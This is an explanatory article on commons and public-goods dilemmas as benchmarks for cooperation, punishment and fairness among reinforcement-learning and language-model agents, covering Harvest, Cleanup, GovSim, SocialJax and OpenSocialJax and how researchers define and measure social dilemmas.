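# Commons dilemmas as tests of cooperation, punishment and fairness in multi-agent learning systems

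## Shared resources, learning agents and the games that join them

A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of and shrinks for everyone when one user takes from it. Standard examples are fisheries, grazing land, groundwater and irrigation systems. Such resources create a commons dilemma, in which each user gains by taking more but all lose if everyone does. Social scientists have studied these dilemmas for decades, in fishing communities and farming villages and later in laboratories with paid volunteers. Since 2017 computer scientists have also built them into small video games played by artificial agents. The early agents learned by trial and error. Many recent ones are large language models that read a description of the situation and reply with a choice. Researchers use the games to measure whether the agents show restraint, whether they punish those who overharvest, and how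 evenly they divide the harvest.

A renewable resource has a stock, the amount present at a given moment, and a flow, the amount the stock yields over a period. In a lake, the stock is the fish and the flow is the fish that hatch. Users can live off the flow indefinitely, but its size depends on the stock, so anyone who takes more than the flow also lowers next season's yield. A stock that falls far enough yields nothing. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) describe the economic prediction that users keep taking as long as each one's own share of the damage from taking one more unit is smaller than the gain from it.

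In a public goods dilemma, each member gains by not contributing to something that benefits all, as when a village needs its irrigation ditches cleared and every farmer would rather the others did it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built one commons game and one public goods game. The difference matters when reading the results, because cooperating means abstaining in a commons dilemma but doing some work in a public goods dilemma. An agent that stands still therefore looks cooperative in a commons game but is a free-rider in a public goods game.

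### Hardin, Ostrom and five fishers

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) made the classic prediction that rational herdsmen sharing an open pasture will ruin it. Each herdsman owns the animals he adds but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails: "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." The political scientist Elinor Ostrom responded with field evidence. *Governing the Commons* (1990) and the case studies around it described fishers, farmers and herders who had made their own rules for a shared resource and sustained it without an outside authority to impose them, as well as others who had tried and failed. Hardin later narrowed his claim, writing in his encyclopedia entry for Econlib that an "unmanaged commons" inevitably ends in ruin. In *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, Janssen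 reviews forty years of case studies and experiments and concludes that a theory of selfish rational actors cannot explain them. Trust, reputation, social norms and a willingness to cooperate if others do all seem to play a part.

The arithmetic of the trap is easiest to see in a lake. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, use one in GovSim, a simulation for language models. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every fisher decides how much to catch, and at the end of the month whatever they have left in the water doubles, up to the cap of 100. If each takes ten tons, 50 remain, the 50 become 100, and the next month looks exactly like the last. This can go on for ever. Small excesses cannot, as the stock at the start of each month makes plain:

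| Catch per fisher | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total per fisher over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 120 tons |
| 11 tons | 100 | 90 | 70 | 30 | 39 tons |
| 12 tons | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 32 tons |

At twelve tons each, the fishers want 60 tons in month three but find only 40. GovSim hands out a short supply unit by unit, at random, so they get eight tons each on average, and the lake is empty. Their average income for the year is 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 tons each, compared with at least 120 for the group that stopped at ten. That group could earn 130 tons each by clearing the lake in December, when nobody needs to leave fish for later. Taking nine tons each would keep the lake going just as long as taking ten, but would bring in only 108 tons each.

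Piatti and colleagues define the sustainability threshold as the largest catch that does not shrink the stock. If *h* is the present stock and *g* the monthly growth factor, it is the largest catch *x* for which *g*(*h* − *x*) is still at least *h*. When the stock doubles each month, the threshold is half of whatever is in the lake. Because the threshold moves with the stock, a fixed quota can become unsustainable when the stock falls. Suppose that one of five fishers takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take ten each. The next month opens with 80 tons. To refill the lake to 100 tons by the following month, the five must hold their joint catch to 30 tons, or six each instead of ten. Like Hardin's herdsman, the greedy fisher still comes out ahead, gaining ten tons and giving up four, while the others lose four each and the group as a whole loses ten.

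Now suppose that nobody repairs the damage and all five fishers go back to taking ten tons. The stock falls from 80 to 60 to 20, and the lake is empty in month four. The greedy fisher ends the year with 44 tons and the others with 34 each. One person's excess in a single month was enough to empty the lake because the other four kept taking ten tons after that was no longer safe. Restraint in a commons therefore requires both a willingness to take less and some attention to the state of the resource and what others have just done.

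### The laboratory commons

In the first laboratory experiments on common-pool resources, in the late 1980s, each participant chose only how much to harvest in each round, and the resource behaved the same way every time. People who chose alone and anonymously overharvested, much as theory predicted. They overharvested much less when they could talk face to face. Letting them pay a fee to fine one another also raised the group's earnings from the resource, though in many experiments the fees and fines together exceeded the gain.

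In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), including Ostrom, added space and real time to the problem. Five participants each moved a figure around a 29-by-29 grid with the arrow keys and pressed the space bar to collect tokens worth two cents each. Empty cells refilled faster when more tokens were nearby. A group that took everything quickly would collect little more than the 210 tokens present at the start, and the grid would stay empty for the rest of the four-minute period. A patient group could expect up to 665 by keeping about half the cells full for most of the period and clearing the grid just before the end. Depending on the period, participants could exchange text messages beforehand, pay one token at any moment to take two away from someone else, do both, or do neither.

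The experiment ran with 165 people in 33 groups. Groups that started without talk or fines emptied the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods than in the first. Talk slowed the harvest and raised earnings, and groups that began with it did not earn significantly less once they lost it. Many had agreed to leave the grid alone for a set time so that it could fill up. Fines introduced on their own, after three periods without them, lowered the group's gross earnings. Groups that had both talk and fines earned less when both were removed, and the drop appeared in the groups that had used the fines. Janssen and colleagues suspect that punishment weakens any agreement the group has made. Participants who could not talk named fear of retaliation as an important reason for not using fines. Those who were fined did fine back 13 per cent of the time without communication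 and 9 per cent of the time with it.

The grid worlds that artificial agents play are based directly on this laboratory game. Game theory gives a clear prediction to test people against when the only decision is a number, but its standard tools no longer do so when players move, the resource changes and there are hundreds of small decisions a minute. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed building a similar game, having self-interested learning agents play it, and observing what patterns emerge. They did not claim that this approach was more realistic than game theory, since it was also a simplification, one that emphasized trial and error.

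### Agents that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program, called an agent, improves its behaviour through trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy is random at first, but actions that tend to lead to high reward become more frequent and others become rarer. After enough play, the agent is usually competent at whatever earns reward. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. Nobody explains the rules to the agent, so if apples grow back faster near other apples, it has to benefit from that fact by accident before its policy can reflect it.

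A partially observed Markov game is the formal model for several agents acting in one world. "Markov" means that the current state and the agents' current actions determine the probability of each possible next state, so the past matters only through its effect on the current state. "Partially observed" means that each agent sees only part of the world. Each agent has its own reward, so their interests can conflict. In an apple-picking game, the state is the position of every agent and every apple. Agents can step, turn or shoot, and each is rewarded for the apples it collects.

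The simplest way to train agents in such a game is independent learning, in which every agent runs its own copy of a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Perolat and colleagues gave each agent a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each available action will bring. The agent acts at random when training starts. Later it tries a random action at one step in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The networks were small by present standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Hughes and colleagues used A3C, a method that adjusts the policy itself, with 24 copies of each agent playing in parallel. Because the other agents are also learning, what an agent has learned about a patch of apples may no longer hold once its neighbours change their habits. This breaks the Markov assumption on which the single-agent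 algorithm rests. Perolat and colleagues accept the problem because they want to describe what such learners do rather than recommend a learning rule.

These agents are selfish in the narrow sense that each one adjusts its policy to raise the expected value of *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is its own reward *t* steps from now and the discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. Perolat and colleagues set *γ* to 0.99 by default. An apple 100 steps away then counts for about 37 per cent of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent, in a game whose episodes last 1,000 steps. So when an agent strips a patch bare, part of the reason may be that the experimenter's choice of *γ* made it short-sighted. The agents also lack much of what Ostrom's fishers relied on, since they cannot bargain, make an agreement or appeal to an official.

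### Harvest and its two rulebooks

Harvest is a grid-world commons game in which apples regrow faster where more apples remain. It has two early versions, which later authors do not always distinguish. Perolat and colleagues called their version the commons game. In it, an agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or fire a beam. It sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, as coloured pixels in which it is blue and every other agent is red. Because the other agents all look the same, it has no lasting way to tell which of them stripped a patch of apples.

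Hughes and colleagues wrote the second version and gave it the name Harvest. Five agents play, each with a view of 15 by 15 squares, and each apple pays a reward of 1. Episodes again last 1,000 steps. In both versions the chance that an apple reappears on an empty site in a given step depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Commons game (2017) | Harvest (2018) |
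|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The zero in the top row matters most, because it means that once the last apple of an isolated patch is eaten, nothing grows there until the next episode. The reward for eating that apple is the same as for any other. An empty site with one apple nearby will probably regrow, though this takes 100 steps on average in the 2017 game and 200, a fifth of an episode, in the 2018 game. The best way to harvest also differs slightly between the games. In the 2018 game, agents can thin a dense patch to three neighbouring apples per site without slowing growth, whereas in the 2017 game growth halves when the count drops from five to four. The 2018 map also adds apples that link one patch to the next, and a sustainable policy has to leave those and harvest where apples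 are dense.

The versions differ more sharply in what one agent can do to another. The 2017 game has a time-out beam, five squares wide, that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the target can't eat while it is out of the game, and the shooter loses time chasing and aiming. Perolat and colleagues chose this over the paid fines used in laboratory experiments because they considered a sanction with effects inside the game more realistic than one that only changes the scores. Unlike a laboratory fine, the beam also reduces harvesting whichever agent it hits, because an absent agent eats no apples.

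Hughes and colleagues went back to fining. When their beam hits, the user loses 1 unit of reward, the value of one apple, and the target loses 50 but stays on the map and can keep eating. A miss carries no penalty. Nobody receives the fine, so each hit lowers the group's total by 51. The ratio is far from that in Janssen's laboratory experiment, where participants paid one token to destroy two. A result about "punishment in Harvest" therefore depends a good deal on which beam the agents had.

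### Cleanup

Cleanup is the public goods game that Hughes and colleagues published alongside Harvest. Apples grow in a field watered by a river some distance away. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until the river is saturated, with 40 per cent of its surface covered. The apple growth rate falls linearly as waste accumulates, reaching zero at saturation. (The paper's supplement gives the growth rate as 0.125 times the river's saturation, which would make apples grow faster as waste increases. The main text describes the relationship correctly.) Every episode starts with a saturated river, so no agent can eat until one of them has cleaned it.

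Agents clean the river with a separate beam, and under the 2018 rules firing it brings neither reward nor penalty. Cleaning still means giving up apples, because an agent at the river is away from the orchard, and the apples its work produces go to whoever is there. Agents can also use the fining beam, on the same terms as in Harvest. If someone else is cleaning, an agent gets more reward by staying in the orchard, but if every agent does so, none of them gets any apples. Hughes and colleagues confirmed by simulation that both of their games have this structure. They also call both dilemmas intertemporal, because the selfish act is rewarded immediately and the harm builds up later.

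In resource economics terms, Harvest is about appropriation, or who takes how much of the flow, while Cleanup is closer to provision, the supply of the stock itself. Perolat and colleagues studied only appropriation. Researchers still use the two games together because it is hard for agents to do well at both for a trivial reason such as inactivity, which helps in Harvest but leads to failure in Cleanup.

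### Language models at the lake

A prompted language-model agent has finished its training before a commons dilemma begins, whereas a reinforcement learner starts with no knowledge and spends thousands of episodes learning a policy that works only for that game. A program describes the situation to the language model in words, the model writes a reply, and the program turns the reply into a move. The model's weights don't change during play, so anything it learns must be included in the text it receives next time, as a record of past rounds or as notes.

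A language model's training text very likely includes many retellings of Hardin, so its restraint or greed may have little to do with the game it is playing. Reward shapes a learning agent's policy, whereas a language model is given the reward as a sentence in its instructions, which it may follow, misread or weigh less than something else the prompt suggests.

GovSim shows what such instructions look like. In the fishery prompt, the model plays John, a fisherman who shares a lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. The prompt gives the 100-ton capacity, the monthly doubling, a worked example of one month and a price of a thousand dollars per ton of fish. It also states that each fisherman wants to optimise his income in the long run. The first paragraph thus includes both the long horizon and the growth rule, which a Harvest agent has to discover by trial and error. Piatti and colleagues say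 that they worded the instructions to avoid nudging the models towards either cooperation or greed.

Each month begins with a harvest and ends with a conversation. The five agents choose their catches privately, and the simulation carries them out simultaneously so that nobody profits from going first. A moderator (the mayor, in the fishery) then announces what each agent took, and the agents talk in ordinary language for as long as they like. Experimenters can turn off the announcement, which lets agents lie about their catches. After the conversation, the remaining fish double. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery has collapsed and the run is effectively over. A run counts as survival if it lasts twelve months, which most of the models tested in 2024 never achieved. The rules give agents no beam or fine for punishing each other, but a fisher who objects to a neighbour's catch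 can complain or take more in response.

The other two scenarios use the same mathematics as the fishing scenario but tell a different story. In the pasture scenario, shepherds decide how many flocks to send onto 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution scenario, factory owners on a river decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1 per cent of the clean water. The grass and the clean water double at the end of the month, as the fish do. A model that manages the lake but ruins the pasture is therefore responding to the wording. Piatti and colleagues loosely describe each scenario as "a type of public goods game". Under the classification Hughes and colleagues use, all three are commons dilemmas, because cooperating means taking less.

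*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses a hybrid kind of agent. A language model writes the policy as a Python program, ten agents run that same program, and the model receives the scores so that it can revise the code. The model itself never plays. Its program can read the complete state of the game, so it is not limited to the narrow window that constrains a Harvest learner, and ten copies of one program can easily coordinate on who should clean. Success in this setting is evidence of the model's ability to design cooperative policies, but it does not show whether the model would cooperate as one of the five agents sharing the lake.

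### The suites in use in 2025 and 2026

Most work now takes its games from a ready-made suite. The oldest in wide use is Melting Pot, which Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues designed to test agents with partners they have never trained with, as described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Its games take between two and sixteen players. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), the second edition has over 50 games, including Clean Up and Commons Harvest, and over 250 test situations. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) still uses the suite, training its agents on Clean Up and five other Melting Pot games.

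Melting Pot is slow, however, and training in it can take more than a thousand processors. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote a set of the games to run on graphics chips, and they report training at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's standard baselines. Three of SocialJax's nine environments are versions of Commons Harvest that differ in their walls. In the open version, any agent can reach any apple, so the agents have to hold back collectively. In the closed version, the apples grow in two rooms with one entrance each, so a single agent can guard a room and drive others off with a beam. In the partnership version, each room has two entrances, so guarding a room takes two agents. Apples that one agent can guard are no longer hard to fence off, and if they stay plentiful, that may reflect ownership more than restraint.

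These games exist in many versions, so a game's name does not fully specify its rules. Cleanup had five players in 2018 and has seven in Melting Pot. Gallego's version has ten players and deducts 1 from a player's reward for every cleaning shot. Its penalty beam combines both known effects, so a player who is hit loses 50 reward and is removed from the game for 25 steps. Cleaning is a clearer sacrifice when it reduces a player's reward directly than when it takes up time, and scores from one version are not comparable with scores from another.

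The newest suite, from October 2026, puts language models into the grid worlds. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) takes Clean Up and Commons Harvest and hides part of the rules. In OpenCleanup, there are fifteen kinds of waste, and agents must find out which ordered pairs of tools remove which kinds. Only seven of the sixteen pairs have any effect, which makes 57,657,600 possible rulebooks. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine both the reward for eating it and how fast it grows back, but agents aren't told how. Apples at the stage that gives the highest reward may regrow most slowly. Hiding the rules removes part of the advantage that GovSim's prompt gives a model, which can still know that commons collapse in general but has to work out how this one behaves.

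Five agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same hidden rules. At every step, each model receives a text message with its 11-by-11 view, its available moves, what it has established about the rules, what it has seen the others do, and its own notes. It cannot talk to the other agents or see their scores. It replies with one action and at most one change to the notes. Between trials it condenses the notes into a short list of lessons, the only part of its own writing that it keeps for the next trial. If the reply is malformed, the agent stays where it is for that step. In OpenCleanup the agent only loses the step, but in OpenHarvest it also eats nothing during it, so a model that has trouble with the reply format can look a little more restrained than it is.

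## What counts as cooperating

In the simplest models of a dilemma, two players each choose an action labelled "cooperate" or "defect", and a table gives their payoffs. Actions in Harvest have no such labels: an agent walks, turns, eats and sometimes fires for a thousand steps, and almost any one of those moves could belong to a careful harvester or a greedy one. Eating an apple does little harm in a dense patch, but eating the last one ruins the patch. Researchers therefore apply the word "cooperate" to a whole policy and then check whether the payoffs to different mixtures of policies form a dilemma.

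### Fear and greed

Four numbers describe a game with two players and two buttons, which game theorists call a matrix game. Each player gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator *S*. In a social dilemma *R* is larger than both *P* and *S*, and yet the players have some reason to defect. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) separates two such reasons. Greed is the motive to exploit a cooperator, measured by *T* − *R*. Fear is the motive to avoid exploitation by a defector, measured by *P* − *S*. The three classic dilemmas combine them differently, as these invented payoffs illustrate:

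| Game | *R* | *S* | *T* | *P* | Greed (*T* − *R*) | Fear (*P* − *S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

A Stag Hunt player who is confident that the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the partner does.

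*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) applied these ideas to learned policies instead of buttons. In its Wolfpack game, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture is worth more if both are nearby. The researchers called policies cooperative if they were trained with a large capture radius and group bonus, and defecting if they were trained with a small radius and bonus. They then paired the policies and recorded what each wolf earned, which produced payoff tables like the one above. These tables included all three classic games, so a description of the hunt was not enough to tell which dilemma the wolves were in.

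### The definition for larger groups

With five players a payoff table needs an entry for each of 32 combinations of choices. Hughes and colleagues simplify matters by counting cooperators. Let *R*c(*k*) be the average payoff to the cooperating policies in a group of *N* players that contains *k* cooperators, and *R*d(*k*) the average payoff to the defecting policies in the same group. Take a game together with two sets of policies that do not overlap, one labelled cooperating and the other defecting. The combination is a sequential social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

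- Universal cooperation pays more than universal defection: *R*c(*N*) > *R*d(0).
- Universal cooperation pays more than being the only cooperator: *R*c(*N*) > *R*c(1).
- Fear or greed, or both, tempts players to defect. With *x* of the others cooperating, the temptation exists when *R*d(*x*) > *R*c(*x* + 1). It is fear if this holds when *x* is small and greed if it holds when *x* is large.

The "+ 1" is there because a player who cooperates adds one to the number of cooperators. Hughes and colleagues include it when plotting their curves but omit it from the written conditions. Their second condition contains *R*c(0), the average payoff to cooperators in a group that has none, and their fear and greed conditions compare *R*d(*i*) with *R*c(*i*). Later papers copied the conditions as printed. Guo and colleagues give the correct indexing in an appendix to *OpenSocialJax*, with *C*(*x*) = *R*c(*x*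 + 1) for the cooperator and *D*(*x*) = *R*d(*x*) for the defector.

Hughes and colleagues also define a dilemma as "intertemporal" if, from any starting state and whatever the other agents do, some defecting policy earns an agent the most over a sufficiently short time.

### A worked case and its diagram

Suppose that in a group of five, each cooperator earns 10*k*, where *k* is the number of cooperators including itself, and each defector earns 10*k* + 15. A player with *x* cooperating neighbours can then choose between 10(*x* + 1) and 10*x* + 15:

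| Others cooperating | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Group total if the player cooperates | Group total if the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 110 | 75 |
| 1 | 20 | 25 | 145 | 110 |
| 2 | 30 | 35 | 180 | 145 |
| 3 | 40 | 45 | 215 | 180 |
| 4 | 50 | 55 | 250 | 215 |

A player gets 5 more by defecting, whatever the other four do, so fear and greed are both present. If all five defect, they get 15 each, compared with 50 each if they all cooperate. A player who switches to cooperating loses 5 but adds 10 to the payoff of each of the other four, which raises the group's total by 35.

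A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots the two payoff columns as lines against the number of other players who cooperate. Here both lines climb by 10 at each step, and the defectors' line is always 5 above the cooperators'. The gap between the lines is what a player gains by defecting, so fear shows at the left end and greed at the right. The slope is how much one more cooperator adds to each other player's payoff. Since the defectors' line is higher throughout, universal defection is the only equilibrium, meaning a state in which no player gains by changing alone. The group's loss is the drop in each player's payoff from 50 when everyone cooperates (the right end of the cooperators' line) to 15 when everyone defects (the left end of the defectors' line).

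The game changes if the payoff lines cross. If the payoff for universal cooperation rises from 50 to 60 and the others stay the same, a player with four cooperating neighbours does better by cooperating too. Greed is then no longer a reason to defect, but fear still is. Universal cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside universal defection, which makes this a five-player Stag Hunt. Whether the players keep cooperating or keep defecting depends on how they start.

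The same example shows why the missing "+ 1" matters. In the original case, a defector earns 15 more than a cooperator in the same group, but a player who switches to defecting gains only 5. If the defector's payoff is cut to 10*k* + 5, defectors still earn 5 more than the cooperators in their group, and the game is a dilemma under the conditions as Hughes and colleagues printed them. But every player now gains 5 by cooperating, whatever the others do, so earning more than the cooperators in the same group is a poor sign of temptation to defect.

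### Where the cooperators and defectors come from

Harvest has too many possible policies to list and sort into cooperating and defecting, so Hughes and colleagues trained agents of each kind by changing the rules for some of them. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, so that those agents could not strip a patch bare. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, so that those agents could only free-ride, and gave the others a small reward for the group's success to encourage them to clean. The payoffs to mixtures of these agents met the conditions for a social dilemma in both games.

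This is a reasonable way to measure the rewards of restraint and free-riding. But a Harvest cooperator of this kind cannot overharvest, and a Cleanup defector cannot help, so the diagrams don't show what an unconstrained agent would learn to do. They also establish the dilemma only for these two sets of policies, which means that calling Harvest a social dilemma is a claim about both the game and a particular choice of players.

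Later researchers instead distinguished cooperators from defectors by their training rewards or their instructions. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained defectors on their own reward and cooperators on a mixture of their own and others' rewards. For *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues used agents trained on their own reward as defectors and agents trained on the whole group's reward as cooperators. *OpenSocialJax* involved no training. The language model GPT-6-Luna played all five agents, and the researchers added a paragraph to each agent's instructions. They told cooperators that they cared about the whole group and would give up some of their own apples for it, and told defectors that they cared only about their own score. The agents didn't know one another's roles.

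| Check | Cooperators | Defectors | Result in the commons game | Result in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Barred from sparse patches, or able to clean | Unrestricted, or unable to clean | Dilemma | Dilemma |
| Willis and colleagues | Trained with shared rewards | Trained on own reward | Defecting always pays | Dilemma; the group total jumps with the second cooperator |
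| *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues | Trained on group reward | Trained on own reward | Fear, no greed | Greed; apples need three cooperators |
| *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues | Instructed to care about the group | Instructed to care about own score | Fear and greed | Greed, no fear |

The disagreement over Harvest matters because it affects what a group needs in order to cooperate. Guo and colleagues found in *SocialJax* that an agent does better to cooperate if everyone else does, which makes the game a kind of Stag Hunt. A group playing that version needs confidence that its members will cooperate. In the other two versions, an agent gains by overharvesting even when everyone else cooperates, so the group needs something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty. A claim that agents "resisted the temptation to defect in Harvest" should therefore come with the diagram for the version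 they played.

In Cleanup, whether fear is present depends on how much one cleaner can do. A lone cooperator in OpenCleanup earns more than it would if nobody cleaned, because it eats some of the apples its work makes grow. That removes fear, although a defector among four cooperators still does better than a fifth cooperator would. Where apples need three cleaners, a lone cleaner gains nothing from its work. The defectors of Hughes and colleagues never clean, while those of Willis and colleagues do, but tend to start cleaning at a higher level of pollution than the cooperators. An agent that one paper calls a defector might therefore count in another as a cooperator that cleans little.

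*OpenSocialJax* raises a separate problem because its instructions describe an attitude and let the model decide how to act on it. The paragraph for cooperators is nearly the same in both games and mentions a willingness to spend time "on work that helps everyone". That fits cleaning a river well enough, but in OpenHarvest helping mostly means leaving apples unpicked, and an agent may care about the group and still misjudge how many to leave. With only three runs for each mixture of roles, the diagram is best read as a check on how this model acts out the two roles.

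A check of this kind sometimes rules a game out as a dilemma. Externality Mushrooms, from the Melting Pot suite, looks like one. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, green ones, worth 2 split among everyone, or blue ones, worth 3 split among everyone else. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Willis and colleagues found that agents who favoured the generous colours generally earned more for themselves, because they got a share when others ate the extra green mushrooms. The group total was highest with one defector. Agents trained in the full group from the start ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, apparently because the benefit of green arrived too late for the learning algorithm to learn from it, so their "defection" was a failure to pursue their own interest. Guo and colleagues, using their own version of the game and their own two kinds of agent,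 had classed Mushrooms as a dilemma driven by fear.

Willis and colleagues could reject the game because they use a stricter definition than Hughes and colleagues. They require that the group's total reward rise whenever one agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the other agents do. Hughes and colleagues compare universal cooperation only with universal defection and with lone cooperation, so the total can rise and fall at intermediate numbers of cooperators.

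### Taggers and non-taggers

Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram for the twelve agents of their commons game a year before the definition existed. They called agents whose policies used the time-out beam taggers and the others non-taggers. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more as a tagger than as a non-tagger however many non-taggers there were, so in equilibrium every agent tagged. The group did best with seven non-taggers and five taggers, so refraining from tagging did not always help the group.

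Universal tagging is thus bad for the group, as universal defection should be, but universal peace was not the best outcome either. Up to a point, tagging others out of the game relieves pressure on the apples, which benefits everyone still harvesting. The total peaks at seven non-taggers, so an eighth does not raise it, and the split between taggers and non-taggers fails the stricter test of Willis and colleagues. In this game, refraining from tagging does not always amount to cooperating over the apples.

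The diagram also changed during training. After 500 episodes, an agent's returns fell when another agent switched from tagging to not tagging, whether or not the first agent was a tagger. After 3,000 episodes, once there were more than five non-taggers, each additional one raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. The map and the apples were the same as before, but the agents had become better at harvesting and shooting, which changed their incentives. A diagram drawn early in training may therefore not match the dilemma that fully trained agents face.

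Perolat and colleagues drew the same kind of diagram for fast and slow agents, for far-sighted and short-sighted agents (discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9), and for agents with large and small neural networks. The diagram can be drawn for any division of agents into two groups. It shows what each group earns in each mixture, but the researcher has to decide on other grounds whether to call either group cooperative.

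All these diagrams also simplify by treating an agent's payoff as depending only on how many others cooperate, and by averaging over everyone with the same label. Willis and colleagues defend this for their games because the agents have equal abilities and start in random places. Cooperators can still settle into very different roles. In a Cleanup group that Willis and colleagues trained with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples. A diagram would average its harvest of zero with the harvests of the other cooperators.

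### Holding back and pitching in

Cooperating means holding back in Harvest but doing work in Clean Up, so researchers have to measure it differently in the two games. For *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues count the waste tiles that agents clean in Clean Up and the apples left on the map in the three Harvest games. Each cleaned tile records something an agent did, but an agent can leave an apple uneaten for many reasons.

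Counting leftover apples is a flawed way to measure cooperation, because the count keeps rising after further restraint stops helping the group, and a group that ate nothing would score very well. Guo and colleagues' own results show this problem. Some agents received an added penalty that disappeared only when all the reward went to others. In the open version of Harvest, these extreme altruists left about 38 apples standing, against 24 for agents trained on the group's total reward, so they were more cooperative by this measure. However, they collected about 255 apples, while the other agents collected 420. Guo and colleagues explain that the altruists avoided apples so that others could have them, and much of the fruit went uneaten.

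One agent's effort also counts for more in a public goods game than one agent's restraint does in a commons. *OpenSocialJax* includes a contest in which five different language models share a map. In OpenCleanup, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river while two of the other models almost stopped. Apples kept growing, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. In OpenHarvest, Claude's rivals took the apples it left to regrow, and the group emptied the orchard as fast as teams made up only of the less restrained models. Claude soon stopped holding back, writing in one run, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

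An agent may hold back while there is some prospect that others will too, then stop once that prospect is gone. Anyone who watched only its later movements would call it a defector, or at least no better than the rest. The label "cooperating policy" can still cover such an agent, because a policy may respond to what others do, but an observer has to see the agent among others who behave differently to apply the label correctly.

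### How much self-interest a game tolerates

The conditions for a dilemma only determine whether a game is one. To measure how severe the conflict is, Willis and colleagues let agents share rewards. Each of *n* agents keeps a fraction *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent *i* then receives *sR*ᵢ plus (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1) times the sum of the others' rewards. At *s* = 1, every agent is entirely selfish. At *s* = 1/*n*, all agents receive the group average and no conflict remains. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every agent still prefers to cooperate, so a high level means a mild dilemma.

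In the worked case above, a player who cooperates loses 5 and gives each of four others 10. After sharing, it loses only 5*s* and gets back 10(1 − *s*). The gain exceeds the loss when *s* is below two-thirds, so the five players have no reason to defect as long as each keeps less than two-thirds of its earnings.

Cooperation can also come in degrees. Willis and colleagues give the example of a fund to which each player may contribute up to a dollar, with the first part of a contribution growing by more than the rest. Suppose there are five players, and the fund triples the first 50 cents of each contribution, doubles anything above that, and divides the total equally among the players. Players who keep less than 40 per cent of their earnings will contribute the whole dollar. Those who keep between 40 and 60 per cent will contribute exactly 50 cents, and those who keep more will contribute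 nothing. Anyone sorting these players into "cooperators" and "defectors" has to decide how large a contribution counts as cooperating.

Harvest is too complicated for such arithmetic, so Willis and colleagues estimated its level by training agents. They used Melting Pot's seven-player versions of Commons Harvest and Clean Up and began with agents that had learned to be selfish. Groups of two to four had kept the apples growing without any sharing, but groups of five or more had exhausted them, because each agent bore a smaller part of the damage it did. The researchers then lowered *s* in stages. In Commons Harvest the group collected 208 apples on average at *s* = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, and further sharing brought no improvement. They put the level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. This means that selfish agents learned to cooperate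 only when they valued another agent's apple at about 40 per cent of their own in Commons Harvest and about half in Clean Up.

These figures depend on the learning algorithm as well as the game. Willis and colleagues count a group as fully cooperating if it does as well as agents that share everything, but in Commons Harvest even those agents did worse than a single agent with the map to itself. Willis and colleagues point out that all the agents would have been better off if six of them had stayed in an empty corner. The figures also depend on the agents' earlier training. Agents that had learned the game alone, and had no selfish habits towards others to unlearn, reached cooperation at slightly higher values of *s*, though more slowly.

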